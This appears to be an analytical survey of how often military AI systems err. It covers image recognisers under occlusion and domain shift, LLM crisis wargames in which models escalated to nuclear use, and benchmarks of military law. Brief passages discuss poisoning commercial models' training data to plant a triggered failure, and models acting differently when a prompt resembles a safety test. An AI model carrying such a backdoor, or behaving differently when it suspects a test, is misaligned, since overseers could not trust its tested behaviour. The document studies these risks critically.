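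Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *RealMath-Eval* that language models' mistakes in school mathematics fell into a few tight patterns, while real students' mistakes were more scattered. However, they used the same prompt to tell every model to write as a student, which may have made the models' mistakes more alike.

None of these experiments involved soldiers, who share training and briefings and can therefore share mistakes. Sullivan cites military research that traced about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, with confirmation bias as a recurring problem. Shared software is easier to correct, because developers can fix every copy at once while an army has to retrain its soldiers, but someone has to discover the mistake first.

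### Errors that nobody discovers

In civilian life, somebody often finds out when an AI system makes an error. Sullivan writes that the judge notices when a chatbot invents legal citations, and plaintiffs sue when a hiring tool discriminates. After a military strike, the people who could best report the error may be dead, and the army may not control the area it struck. Analysts tend to see what they expected to see, and institutions reward reports of success. Secrecy also limits outside checks, because researchers can't get classified data. The state secrets privilege and limits on government liability can keep a failure out of court.

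An error does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. A mistake that happens twice a week does its damage twice if someone finds it after one week, and 104 times if finding it takes a year. Bad records also hide poor calibration. If five of 100 strikes hit civilians and the army records four of those as successes, its files will show 99% accuracy. The software will then appear to meet a 99% threshold when its true accuracy is 95%, and retraining it on those files would train it to repeat those mistakes.

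Sullivan argues that missing feedback makes military AI an exception to the view of AI as a "normal technology". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that view, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, because caution, regulation and the difficulty of changing established routines slow it down. They too make an exception for military AI, which Sullivan attributes to secrecy, competition that rewards speed, and losses that fall on others, such as taxpayers and civilians near the target. He cites a Pentagon strategy that requires the department to accept imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. The strategy also puts exercises that make no meaningful use of AI under budget review.

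This argument about institutions is not based on measured error rates, and one of Sullivan's own examples is partly evidence against it. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed technology accelerator, invites foreign companies to test weapons at the front, and its head says that expert feedback comes "almost instantly". War does expose some errors quickly. An operator sees a drone miss a tank, and an army whose software confuses friend and foe loses its own soldiers. But the army may never learn whether the men in a destroyed house were fighters. Feedback in civilian use has gaps too, such as when an employer can't see how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Sullivan's argument is strongest for false positives that kill civilians, because the army suffers little of the harm and may not investigate thoroughly.

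### Uses that tolerate errors

Much military work does not involve choosing whom to strike. A bad forecast of spare-parts demand may leave a lorry idle, but a quartermaster will notice the empty shelf. Kuntz accepts lower accuracy for software that scans millions of hours of video for possible roadside bombs, because analysts review its findings without severe time pressure before anyone treats an object as a target.

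The threshold rule supports her. A false alarm wastes a minute of an analyst's time, while a missed bomb could kill a patrol. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being a bomb. The software will still be useful even if most of what it flags is harmless.

Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* draws the same line for foundation models, which do well where false positives are cheap, as in a list of people to market a product to. The article also repeats a report by the Israeli publication +972 that Lavender, a system Israel has used to assemble target lists, had an error rate of nearly 10%. In a mailing list, that would waste some postage. (The article counts Lavender among foundation models, but Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, whose paper *Mind the Gap* (2024) it covers,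 write that it is not one.)

So the reply holds for many uses, but in the first pass over video, only false positives are tolerable. Analysts review the clips that the software flags, but nobody reviews the millions of hours that it doesn't, so a missed bomb stays missed. Whether false positives are tolerable also depends on how the list is used. Suppose a busy headquarters began passing flagged objects straight to strike planners, who had seconds for each. The software would make the same errors as before, but a false alarm could now lead to a strike instead of taking up a minute of an analyst's time. With the threshold still at 1%, the army could be striking objects that were almost certainly harmless.

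## Experiments on recognition models under changed conditions

Experiments on recognition models usually keep the model fixed, change the images in a known way and compare accuracy before and after.

### Snow, rain and solid obstacles

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a foundation model that learned to match images from the internet with their captions. It can sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on by comparing each image with the names of the categories, which is called zero-shot classification. This appeals to armies because they have few labelled images of many types of vehicle. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models of this type on images of military vehicles with part of each image hidden.

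The researchers collected about 50 public photographs for each of 18 classes, including T-72 and Leopard 2 tanks, BMP-1 troop carriers and military trucks. They used 20 per class for training and validation, which left about 540 for the test. They then covered between 0% and 100% of each photograph with grey, in steps of five percentage points, using five patterns. Dots one to three pixels wide represented snow, and near-vertical streaks represented rain. The third pattern was a solid edge that slid across the picture, as if the vehicle were emerging from behind a building, and the fourth was six solid vertical bars, like tree trunks. The fifth blanked out random squares of a grid.

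The robustness score is a model's average accuracy across all levels of cover, divided by its accuracy on clear pictures. A mid-sized model called Perception Encoder classified 81.0% of the clear pictures correctly. Its robustness score was 78.8% for the sliding edge and 81.1% for the bars, but only 60.4% for snow and 62.2% for rain. With about 80% of the picture hidden, it was right about 59% of the time when bars covered the picture, compared with 21% for rain.

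The grid squares scored 76.7%, almost as high as the solid obstacles. The squares are scattered like snow but much larger, so the fineness of the pattern seems to do more harm than the scatter. This may be because these models cut a picture into small patches before comparing them. A solid block wipes out some patches and leaves the rest clean, while snow damages nearly all of them. Heat maps showing which parts of the picture influenced one model fit this explanation. With the sliding edge, the visible part of the vehicle still had the most influence, but with rain, the background's influence had begun to grow when only 20% of the picture was covered.

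Accuracy on clear pictures poorly predicted performance in snow. Two of the original CLIP models each scored 34.8% on clear pictures, but the one that used patches had a snow score of 60.0% and the other, a convolutional network, 38.2%. Larger models were more robust in this experiment. The average score across all five patterns rose from 56.0% for the smallest Perception Encoder to 76.6% for the largest.

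An army with some labelled pictures would normally fine-tune a model, which means training it further on those pictures. Van Woerden and colleagues did this in two ways, using 16 pictures per class. A linear probe trains only the final layer, which chooses the category, while full fine-tuning adjusts the whole model. The table's last column is the product of the other two.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on clear pictures | Robustness score in snow | Average accuracy over all levels of snow |
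|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% |
| Linear probe | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30% |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.3% | 44.5% | 42% |

Both kinds of fine-tuning raised accuracy on clear pictures and lowered the robustness score. But the score is relative to clear-picture accuracy, so it can fall even if the model makes fewer mistakes in snow. Full fine-tuning lowered the score even though the model was at least as accurate as the one without fine-tuning at every level of snow. With 30% of the picture covered, however, the linear probe was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the model without fine-tuning. This six-point gap suggests a real loss of accuracy but doesn't establish one, because it comes from a single run on about 540 pictures.

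Because only the grey overlay changed, the experiment gives good evidence that the overlay caused the losses. It gives weaker evidence about real snow, which also settles on the vehicle and changes the background. The test included no civilian vehicles, so it could not show how often a model would mark a bus as a tank. It could show a model confusing a T-72 with a Leopard 2, an error that might endanger the Leopard's crew.

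### Mines at a new site

In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 landmine detectors from nine design families on images of Italian grass and gravel, then tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States. The images came from a camera on a ground robot and showed harmless stand-ins for two small mines, the PFM-1 "butterfly" and the PMA-2 "starfish".

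Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. A detection counts as correct if the detector identifies the right mine and its box overlaps the true one closely enough. The table shows four of the detectors.

| Detector | Score, Italy | Score, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, Italy | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 84.7% | 39.7% | 91.8% | 45.9% |
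| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 80.5% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 78.5% | 57.5% | 90.1% | 85.9% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 0.779 | 0.449 | 76.4% | 36.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% |

All 35 detectors did worse in the United States, but by very different amounts. YOLOv12-Small fell from first place in the Italian test to 15th in the American one, while RF-DETR-Large rose from 18th to first. A buyer who relied on the Italian test would have picked YOLOv12-Small, which missed 60% of the mines in the American test. RF-DETR-Large still missed about a third of them, and it processed only 22 images a second on the team's hardware, compared with 401 for YOLOv12-Small, so a small drone might not be able to run it.

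Larger models were not consistently better. In the D-FINE family, the XLarge model has twice as many parameters as the Large model but scored 0.449 in the United States, while the Large model scored 0.569. In the RF-DETR family, the larger model scored 0.799 and the smaller one 0.600. The team trained each detector only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also did not isolate which part of a detector's design made it robust.

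D-FINE-XLarge's figures are the most misleading. At the new site its precision rose to almost 98%, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the mines. An operator who checked only the mines it reported would have thought it excellent. Part of the rise in precision may come from label shift, since 81% of the American images contain a mine, compared with 27% of the Italian test images. The loss of recall must have another cause, such as the mines' appearance or surroundings. The team set each detector's threshold using Italian images, and the detectors would have found more mines with lower thresholds. But choosing the right thresholds for the new site would require labelled images from that site.

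Terrain, slope, camera angle, distance, and the size and colour of the mines changed along with the country. The experiment therefore measures the loss from all these changes together and can't show how much each one contributed.

Lekhak and colleagues first had to correct the dataset. In the original Italian labels, only 62.1% of the boxes matched a box in the corrected version, and they covered only 51.1% of its mines. In the American labels, someone had swapped the codes for the two mine types. When the team reversed the swap and rescored the same predictions, the average score of five YOLOv8-family detectors rose from 10.1% to 35.0%. The swap therefore accounted for almost 25 points of the detectors' apparent failure to cope with a new country.

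### New cameras and a new kind of damage

In *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, Silva, Remer and colleagues (2026) tested a similar change on civilian traffic. They combined 84,835 vehicle images from seven public Brazilian datasets. Of these, 57,798 came from fixed traffic cameras and the rest from more varied settings. They tested four model designs on three tasks: judging whether an image showed the front or rear of the vehicle, whether enough of the vehicle was visible to identify its make and model, and whether its colour was readable. They trained each design three times for every test.

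The researchers' main measure, macro F1, combines precision and recall for each of the two possible answers and averages the results. On the colour task, the four designs scored between 90.1% and 93.2% when the training and test images came from the same mixture of datasets. When the researchers trained them on the varied images and tested them on the traffic cameras, they scored between 73.6% and 77.5%. Changing the source of the images lowered each design's score by 13 to 19 points, while the best and worst designs differed by less than four points in either test.

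Most but not all of Silva and colleagues' results support their conclusion that the source of the images matters more than the design of the model. In one test, the training and test images came from different datasets, though both included traffic cameras and varied settings. On the front-or-rear task, the EfficientNetV2 model scored 96.3% and the smaller YOLO11s scored 74.2%. They had been only three points apart on the ordinary mixed test, so, as with the mines, that test gave little sign of how much the choice of model could matter.

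The direction of the change also mattered. EfficientNetV2 scored 99.2% on the front-or-rear task when trained on traffic-camera images and tested on the varied images, but only 76.4% when trained on the varied images and tested on the traffic-camera images. The training sets differed in size, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a model that loses little accuracy in one direction may lose much more in the other.

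Overall accuracy did not show one of the largest losses. On the visibility task, EfficientNetV2 was 96.6% accurate on the mixed test and 96.8% accurate when moved from traffic-camera images to varied images. But its F1 score for obscured vehicles, which it was supposed to reject, fell from 84.9% to 47.5%. Only 2.4% of the vehicles in the varied images are obscured, so software that called every vehicle visible would have been 97.6% accurate, more than any of the four designs. This low share probably explains some of the fall in F1, because obscured vehicles make up 16% of the traffic-camera images.

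Unlike the previous two experiments, *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (2024) moved civilian models into a war. It took neural networks trained only on images of buildings after natural disasters, applied them to Ukraine, and compared them with networks also trained on Ukrainian images. Both kinds recognised undamaged buildings about equally well. The networks trained only on disaster images did poorly on moderate damage, which looks different when weapons cause it. Training on Ukrainian data improved the results in most cases.

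This pattern makes sense because an intact roof looks much the same in peace and war. The same model can therefore transfer well for one task and badly for another. An aid agency could use the disaster-trained networks to find streets that had escaped damage, but a commander assessing a strike would care about the category on which the networks performed worst.

### A new viewing angle

The best-known military example of such a failure comes from a Defense One report that Air Force Magazine (2021) picked up in December 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the US Air Force tested an experimental target recogniser, first with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then with data from another sensor looking for multiple missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air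 Force intelligence official, said the algorithm was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

Simpson said that the algorithm was 90% confident in its answers but right 25% of the time. The 90% in the headline is this confidence figure, though it is easy to misread as an earlier test result. Defense One gives no accuracy figure for the original angle and reports only that the program performed well in perfect conditions. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the system scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

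This experiment is weaker than the others because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, the 25% accuracy is a rough spoken figure, and nobody gave the number of images. The recogniser's overconfidence may be the more useful finding. Three-quarters of its answers were wrong, yet they would have passed the 80% confidence threshold that applies when a false positive is four times as harmful as a miss.

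Simpson blamed the training data. Defense One adds that developers of driverless cars can respond to such failures by collecting more pictures, since pedestrians and streetlights are easy to photograph from every angle. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get, and an army may have many overhead images but few of any other kind. This is a good reason to expect viewpoint errors to last longer in military systems, even if they are no more common at first.

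*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) later measured how viewing angle affects the recognition of vehicles in radar images. Recognisers scored between 83% and 89% when the radar pointed down at the same angle as in training. When they were trained at one angle and tested at another 15 degrees away, they averaged 57.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. As the angle changes, shadows lengthen or shorten and different parts of the vehicle reflect most strongly. These effects change fastest when the radar points steeply down, so moving from an oblique to a near-vertical view could plausibly reduce accuracy at least as much as the Air Force saw, though the Air Force sensor may not have been a radar.

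Adding a second training angle helped surprisingly little. Recognisers trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, and those trained at both 30 and 60 degrees scored 71.3%. The total number of training images was the same, so the recognisers trained at two angles had fewer images per angle. The researchers did not test whether many more images at every angle would help. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), an earlier benchmark of radar images, also found that a change of angle affected targets' appearance more than a change in the radar's frequency band or polarisation. Its researchers had not found a good remedy.

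### Data that age

Software that examines computer files and network traffic has the same problem. In a report for the US Air Force from the research organisation RAND, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied cybersecurity software that detects network intruders or identifies malware. They found that the standard datasets for both tasks suffer from distribution shift, which can significantly limit how well the software works.

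Here the conditions change over time, and Steier and colleagues found that the age of the data matters as well as their quality. Developers usually want as much training data as possible, but if only recent data are useful, they have less to train on, which limits how good the software can become.

The RAND team recommends dividing a dataset into segments to estimate how fast performance decays. Suppose a detector trained on January's traffic is right 96% of the time in February, 94% in March and 92% in April. Its accuracy is falling by two percentage points a month, so if its owner requires at least 90%, it will need retraining by June. The team calls the time before a system needs retraining its shelf life. Most of the image experiments provide no equivalent of this practical measure because they compare only two sets of conditions.

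A shelf life calculated this way assumes that future change will resemble past change. This may be reasonable for gradual shifts in office traffic, but an attacker can adopt a new method overnight. Steier and colleagues also recommend statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples, for example packet sizes in January and June. The test needs no labels, but like any comparison of inputs alone, it can miss concept shift and flag harmless changes.

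### From a measured loss to an error rate in war

To turn these results into an error rate for a war, an army would have to weight each loss by how often its cause occurs. The weights can decide which model is better. In the snow experiment, the linear probe beat the model without fine-tuning by 28.4 points on clear pictures but lost to it by six points when snow covered 30% of the picture. If those were the only two conditions, the linear probe would be the better choice unless more than about 83% of the pictures had that much snow.

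The experiment can't supply that percentage. Weather records might, at least for a known region and season, though they would not show how much of each vehicle the snow hid. An army choosing between a fully fine-tuned model and one with no fine-tuning could pick the fine-tuned one without knowing the percentage, because it did at least as well at every level of snow.

Weather records do not help with changes that an opponent makes on purpose. In all these image experiments, the researchers or the circumstances set the conditions, and nobody tried to find the worst one. The grey dots were placed at random, but a soldier can put netting over the parts of a vehicle that a recognition model relies on most.

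Ihor Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, where targets are not camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's impression, unsupported by a published test, and it reflects both how often Russian units use camouflage and how much camouflage impairs the software. An experiment on camouflaged vehicles could measure the impairment, but only for the kinds of camouflage that the researchers had already seen.

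## Experiments on language models given military tasks

A language model writes text, so most of its military work is office work. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) concluded that the ability to summarise and generate text directly supports many military uses. A military staff might use a commercial model to summarise the day's intelligence reports, suggest and rank responses, and draft a plan for the one the commander picks. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical officer at US European Command who gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter Russia.

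Several faults seen in civilian chatbots could also occur in this work. The model may hallucinate a unit that isn't in the reports, or leave out one that is. It may answer differently when an officer rewords the question or asks it again. It may agree with the user, so an officer who writes that an attack looks imminent gets a summary supporting that view. It may misread the situation, for example by mistaking an exercise for preparation for an invasion. An early mistake carries forward, because the ranked options depend on the summary and the plan depends on the options.

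Most of the published experiments are crisis simulations, from which researchers can learn a good deal about models' inconsistency and judgement but little about hallucination in long summaries.

### The simulations of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a language model play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, each leader chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

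The study's escalation score assigns each action points: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 points per country to 26.02. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario and about 7% of GPT-4-Base's, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one in any scenario.

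The evidence that the score rose steadily is weaker than the evidence that it jumped at the start, because most of the differences between the first and last days were not statistically significant. The score also depends heavily on its weights, which count fifteen acts of posturing as equal to one nuclear strike. GPT-4-Base's results are the most alarming, but they are weak evidence about the products an army would buy, which, unlike GPT-4-Base, have had safety training.

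A high score also doesn't show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, play out a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams in 80 games per set-up. Players could choose from 21 actions over two moves, and the researchers compared how often experts and models chose each one.

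GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon do the targeting. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, which ranked protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation last. The model may have been following the first priority at the expense of the last.

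The models were poor at representing different kinds of people. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the actions chosen. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to discuss the problem. A military staff that asked such a model to argue for and against a plan might get little real opposition. But Lamparth and colleagues asked the models to imitate a team of experts, which is a different task from giving advice.

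*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) used the same Taiwan crisis but let the models write their recommendations freely. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models. Each model answered the same prompt 20 times in each of 20 simulations. The inconsistency score measures how much each pair of answers differs in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gave a score of 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so the researchers treated 0.25 or more as a real difference in content. No pair of answers from any model counted as consistent.

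For example, two of GPT-4's answers, which scored 0.73, began with talks through the United Nations. One then recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the other recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and authorising non-lethal force. Neither is plainly wrong, but a president would get different advice depending on which answer the model gave.

Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Shrivastava and colleagues set it to zero for the OpenAI models and gave them 20 rewordings of the same prompt. The answers still differed in content, about as much as answers to an identical prompt did at a temperature of 0.2 and much less than at the default of 1.0. The paper's abstract gives rewording a larger role than these results support. Still, an army that fixes the temperature for everyone should expect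 some variation, because it can't make every officer phrase a question the same way.

### Newer models and better prompts

Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, tested whether a user could reduce the escalation that Rivera and colleagues had found. They replayed the neutral scenario ten times per setting with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. The average escalation score was 6.37 at a temperature of 1.0 and 3.33 at a temperature close to zero. Asking the model to write down thoughts on de-escalation before it acted reduced the score at a temperature of 1.0 by 57%, to 2.76.

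They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment does show that some of the escalation came from default settings, but it covers one model and one scenario, and the escalation scores still rose during the game under every setting. The score also doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that gave up everything could get a good score. If fewer than 50 extra words in a prompt of about 1,800 can halve escalation, careless wording might increase it just as easily.

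In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers against each other in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

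At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule meant to represent accidents occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. Since these accidents occurred in 86% of the games, some of the tactical nuclear use may have been accidental too.

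GPT-5.2 seemed to act much more aggressively when games had a deadline. In games without one, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always crossed the threshold and won 75% of the time. Payne warns that a model that looks restrained in one test may be dangerous in another. He also notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other features.

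Several players misread their opponents in the deadline games. Claude was winning one game a turn before the end when it wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat suggested that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini once correctly warned that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but still wrongly predicted no more than another threat.

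*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced the long game with single multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Changing the countries and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, at a temperature of 1 and with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. No answer counted as correct, so the researchers measured how often models chose each option and how often they gave the same answer when a prompt was repeated.

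In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. The table shows how consistent the models were on these scenarios.

| Model | Prompts with the same answer all five times | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
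| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers was high largely because it was inconsistent, since 78% of those answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers.

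The country a model was advising affected its answers more than the added sentences did. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Because the added sentences hint at an answer, this is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether a model agrees with its user.

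### Which findings held

Newer models were still inconsistent and still differed greatly from one another. The size of the inconsistency is hard to compare across the years because Shrivastava and colleagues scored free text, while Jensen and colleagues counted repeated choices.

Nuclear use occurred in 95% of Payne's games but in under 2% of Jensen's answers, partly because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once.

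Differences in counting can't explain all of the variation in results, though. Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 86% of its games in Payne's study, while the slightly newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in Jensen's questions. The model version may explain some of this gap, but so may the setting, because Payne's players could lose the game and faced an opponent who kept applying pressure. The lack of de-escalation seen in 2024 did not hold generally either, since Gemini chose "no escalation" in 58% of its answers to Jensen's escalation questions.

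The 2026 experiments had no human players, so they can't show whether newer models are closer to experts than GPT-4o was. Lamparth's comparison remains useful mainly as a design that someone could repeat.

### Games and staff work

Jensen's questions did not let models ask for more information, consult an ally or attach conditions to a proposal, as an officer preparing advice can. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation and 39% of those in other areas. On arms control, every model that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation. Forcing a choice can therefore make a model look more extreme or erratic than it would in a conversation.

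A military product also adds its own instructions, documents and tools to the model. Jensen and colleagues say each such system needs separate testing because it may behave differently from the model alone. The simulation results can't be used to calculate an error rate for Maven, for example, even when the tested model belongs to a family that Maven has used.

A model may also act differently if it treats the setting as a game. Games reward winning, and much of the writing about nuclear strategy treats bold moves as clever, so a model might be more aggressive in a game than in a real crisis. It might also be more restrained if the prompt resembles a safety test. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by not mentioning a simulation and telling the models that their actions had real consequences. Lamparth and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a prompt stressing that the players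 were only role-playing, and the results were the same, within the margin of error, as without that emphasis. This is mildly reassuring for those two models, but both versions of the prompt described a wargame, so the test did not compare a game with a real crisis.

### Accuracy on military documents

Tests with known right answers avoid some of these problems. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested whether models knew the rules of military law and doctrine, such as limits on the use of force. The best models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, scored above 93% in most categories, while weaker models scored between 69% and 84%. Even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. The top-scoring models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

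Applying a rule in a confused situation is harder than recognising the rule. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Military-law experts marked the legal constraints in each scenario. Models small enough to run on a device at the front had legal violation rates approaching 70%, while the best commercial models mostly complied. Performance fell sharply when the researchers withheld information or compressed the models to fit on smaller hardware. It improved when the models wrote out their reasoning first.

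Li and colleagues deliberately built the scenarios around dilemmas such as human shields and protected buildings, so the 70% does not estimate how often such a model would break the law in ordinary use. The gap between models is more informative. A headquarters with a good connection can use a large model, but a unit whose communications are jammed may have only the small one, just when it also has the least information.

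Further training on military material might narrow that gap. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on American doctrine, government documents and ten years of defence news. The model improved on defence questions and remained competitive on general ones. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), a French study, reports a similar result for Mistral-7B, the model Elbaum and Panter used. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), a developer's paper about a small model that can run on local hardware, claims parity with GPT-5 on military tasks in its title.

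These comparisons probably overstate how well the tuned models perform. Park and colleagues kept the test passages out of the training data, but the same automated process wrote the training questions and the original test questions, so the tuned model had been trained on questions in the test's style. They also used GPT-5 to discard questions that couldn't be answered from the source passage. This makes the test of knowledge fairer, but it removes the cases where the correct response is that the document doesn't contain the answer, which are the most likely to expose hallucination.

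Knowing doctrine also doesn't make a model's judgement stable. Lamparth and colleagues expect that tuning on classified data would change how likely a model is to prefer each strategy but wouldn't guarantee its behaviour. None of the three papers on tuned models repeated the crisis simulations to test this.

### The dispute over use

The best argument in *Mind the Gap* applies even to a model that passes every accuracy test. Military and safety-critical systems normally require traceability, a record of every component and how it was made. Commercial foundation models learn from web text and from ratings by workers whom the military buyer can't identify. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that an opponent could plant material in either source to make the model fail when a particular cue appears. Ordinary tests would miss the fault unless they included that cue.

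Tuning doesn't solve this. Park's model was tuned on American doctrine, but it still depends on Alibaba's original training, which the American military can't inspect. Building a military model from scratch would help with traceability, though Khlaaf and her co-authors concede that it would not fix inaccuracy. Their evidence is mainly demonstrations that such attacks are possible, and it includes no case from a fielded military system. This justifies caution about targeting, where one triggered failure could kill many people, but it is a weaker reason to ban a tool that summarises published documents for an analyst who can open the originals.

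Kuntz would allow generative AI for analysts but not yet in firing networks. The best argument for this distinction is that an analyst has time to check a claim against its source, while a firing network may act before anyone can. Jensen's unstable results also support the distinction, since an analyst writing a report can ask a model the same question five times and compare the answers, which is often impossible when a missile is incoming. The distinction is harder to maintain when an analyst's summary later becomes part of a target file, because the person who approves the strike may never see the original reports.

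Supporters point first to speed. Matthew Strohmeyer, an Air Force colonel who helped run Pentagon tests of five language models in 2023, is quoted by Rivera and colleagues saying the technology could be ready for military use "in the very near term". But *Mind the Gap* reports that Jane Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, has warned of security weaknesses built into commercial models and advised against using them in operations.

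A former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery proposes a compromise in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. A general language model could organise the work while specialist tools, each tested and approved for one function, carry it out. If asked how many launchers are at a site, the language model would pass the question to an approved image recogniser and report its count. This would reduce the risk of hallucination, but the model could still pick the wrong tool or misreport the result, so testers would have to check the combined system as well as its parts.

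The most attractive argument for these models is that they could catch human mistakes. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) proposes using them to compare targeting decisions with past cases and to gather scattered reports of civilian harm. It cites the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 as an example of human error. In a hypothetical case, a staff plans 200 strikes, ten of them against the wrong target. A model flags 30 plans for review, including six of the ten mistaken ones. The staff reviews 24 sound plans unnecessarily but stops six wrongful strikes. This benefit depends on the staff checking the other 170 plans as carefully as they would without the model.

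RAND's commentary also identifies a weakness in this idea. Elderly, poor and rural people are less likely to be active online, so they may be missing from the data a model searches. A checker that relied on social media would be least likely to flag a strike on a village where few people have phones.

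## Experiments on people who act on AI output

When a person decides what to do with a system's reports, the error rate that matters is the rate for the person and the software together. A reviewer catches some of the software's errors and lets others through, but can also reject correct reports.

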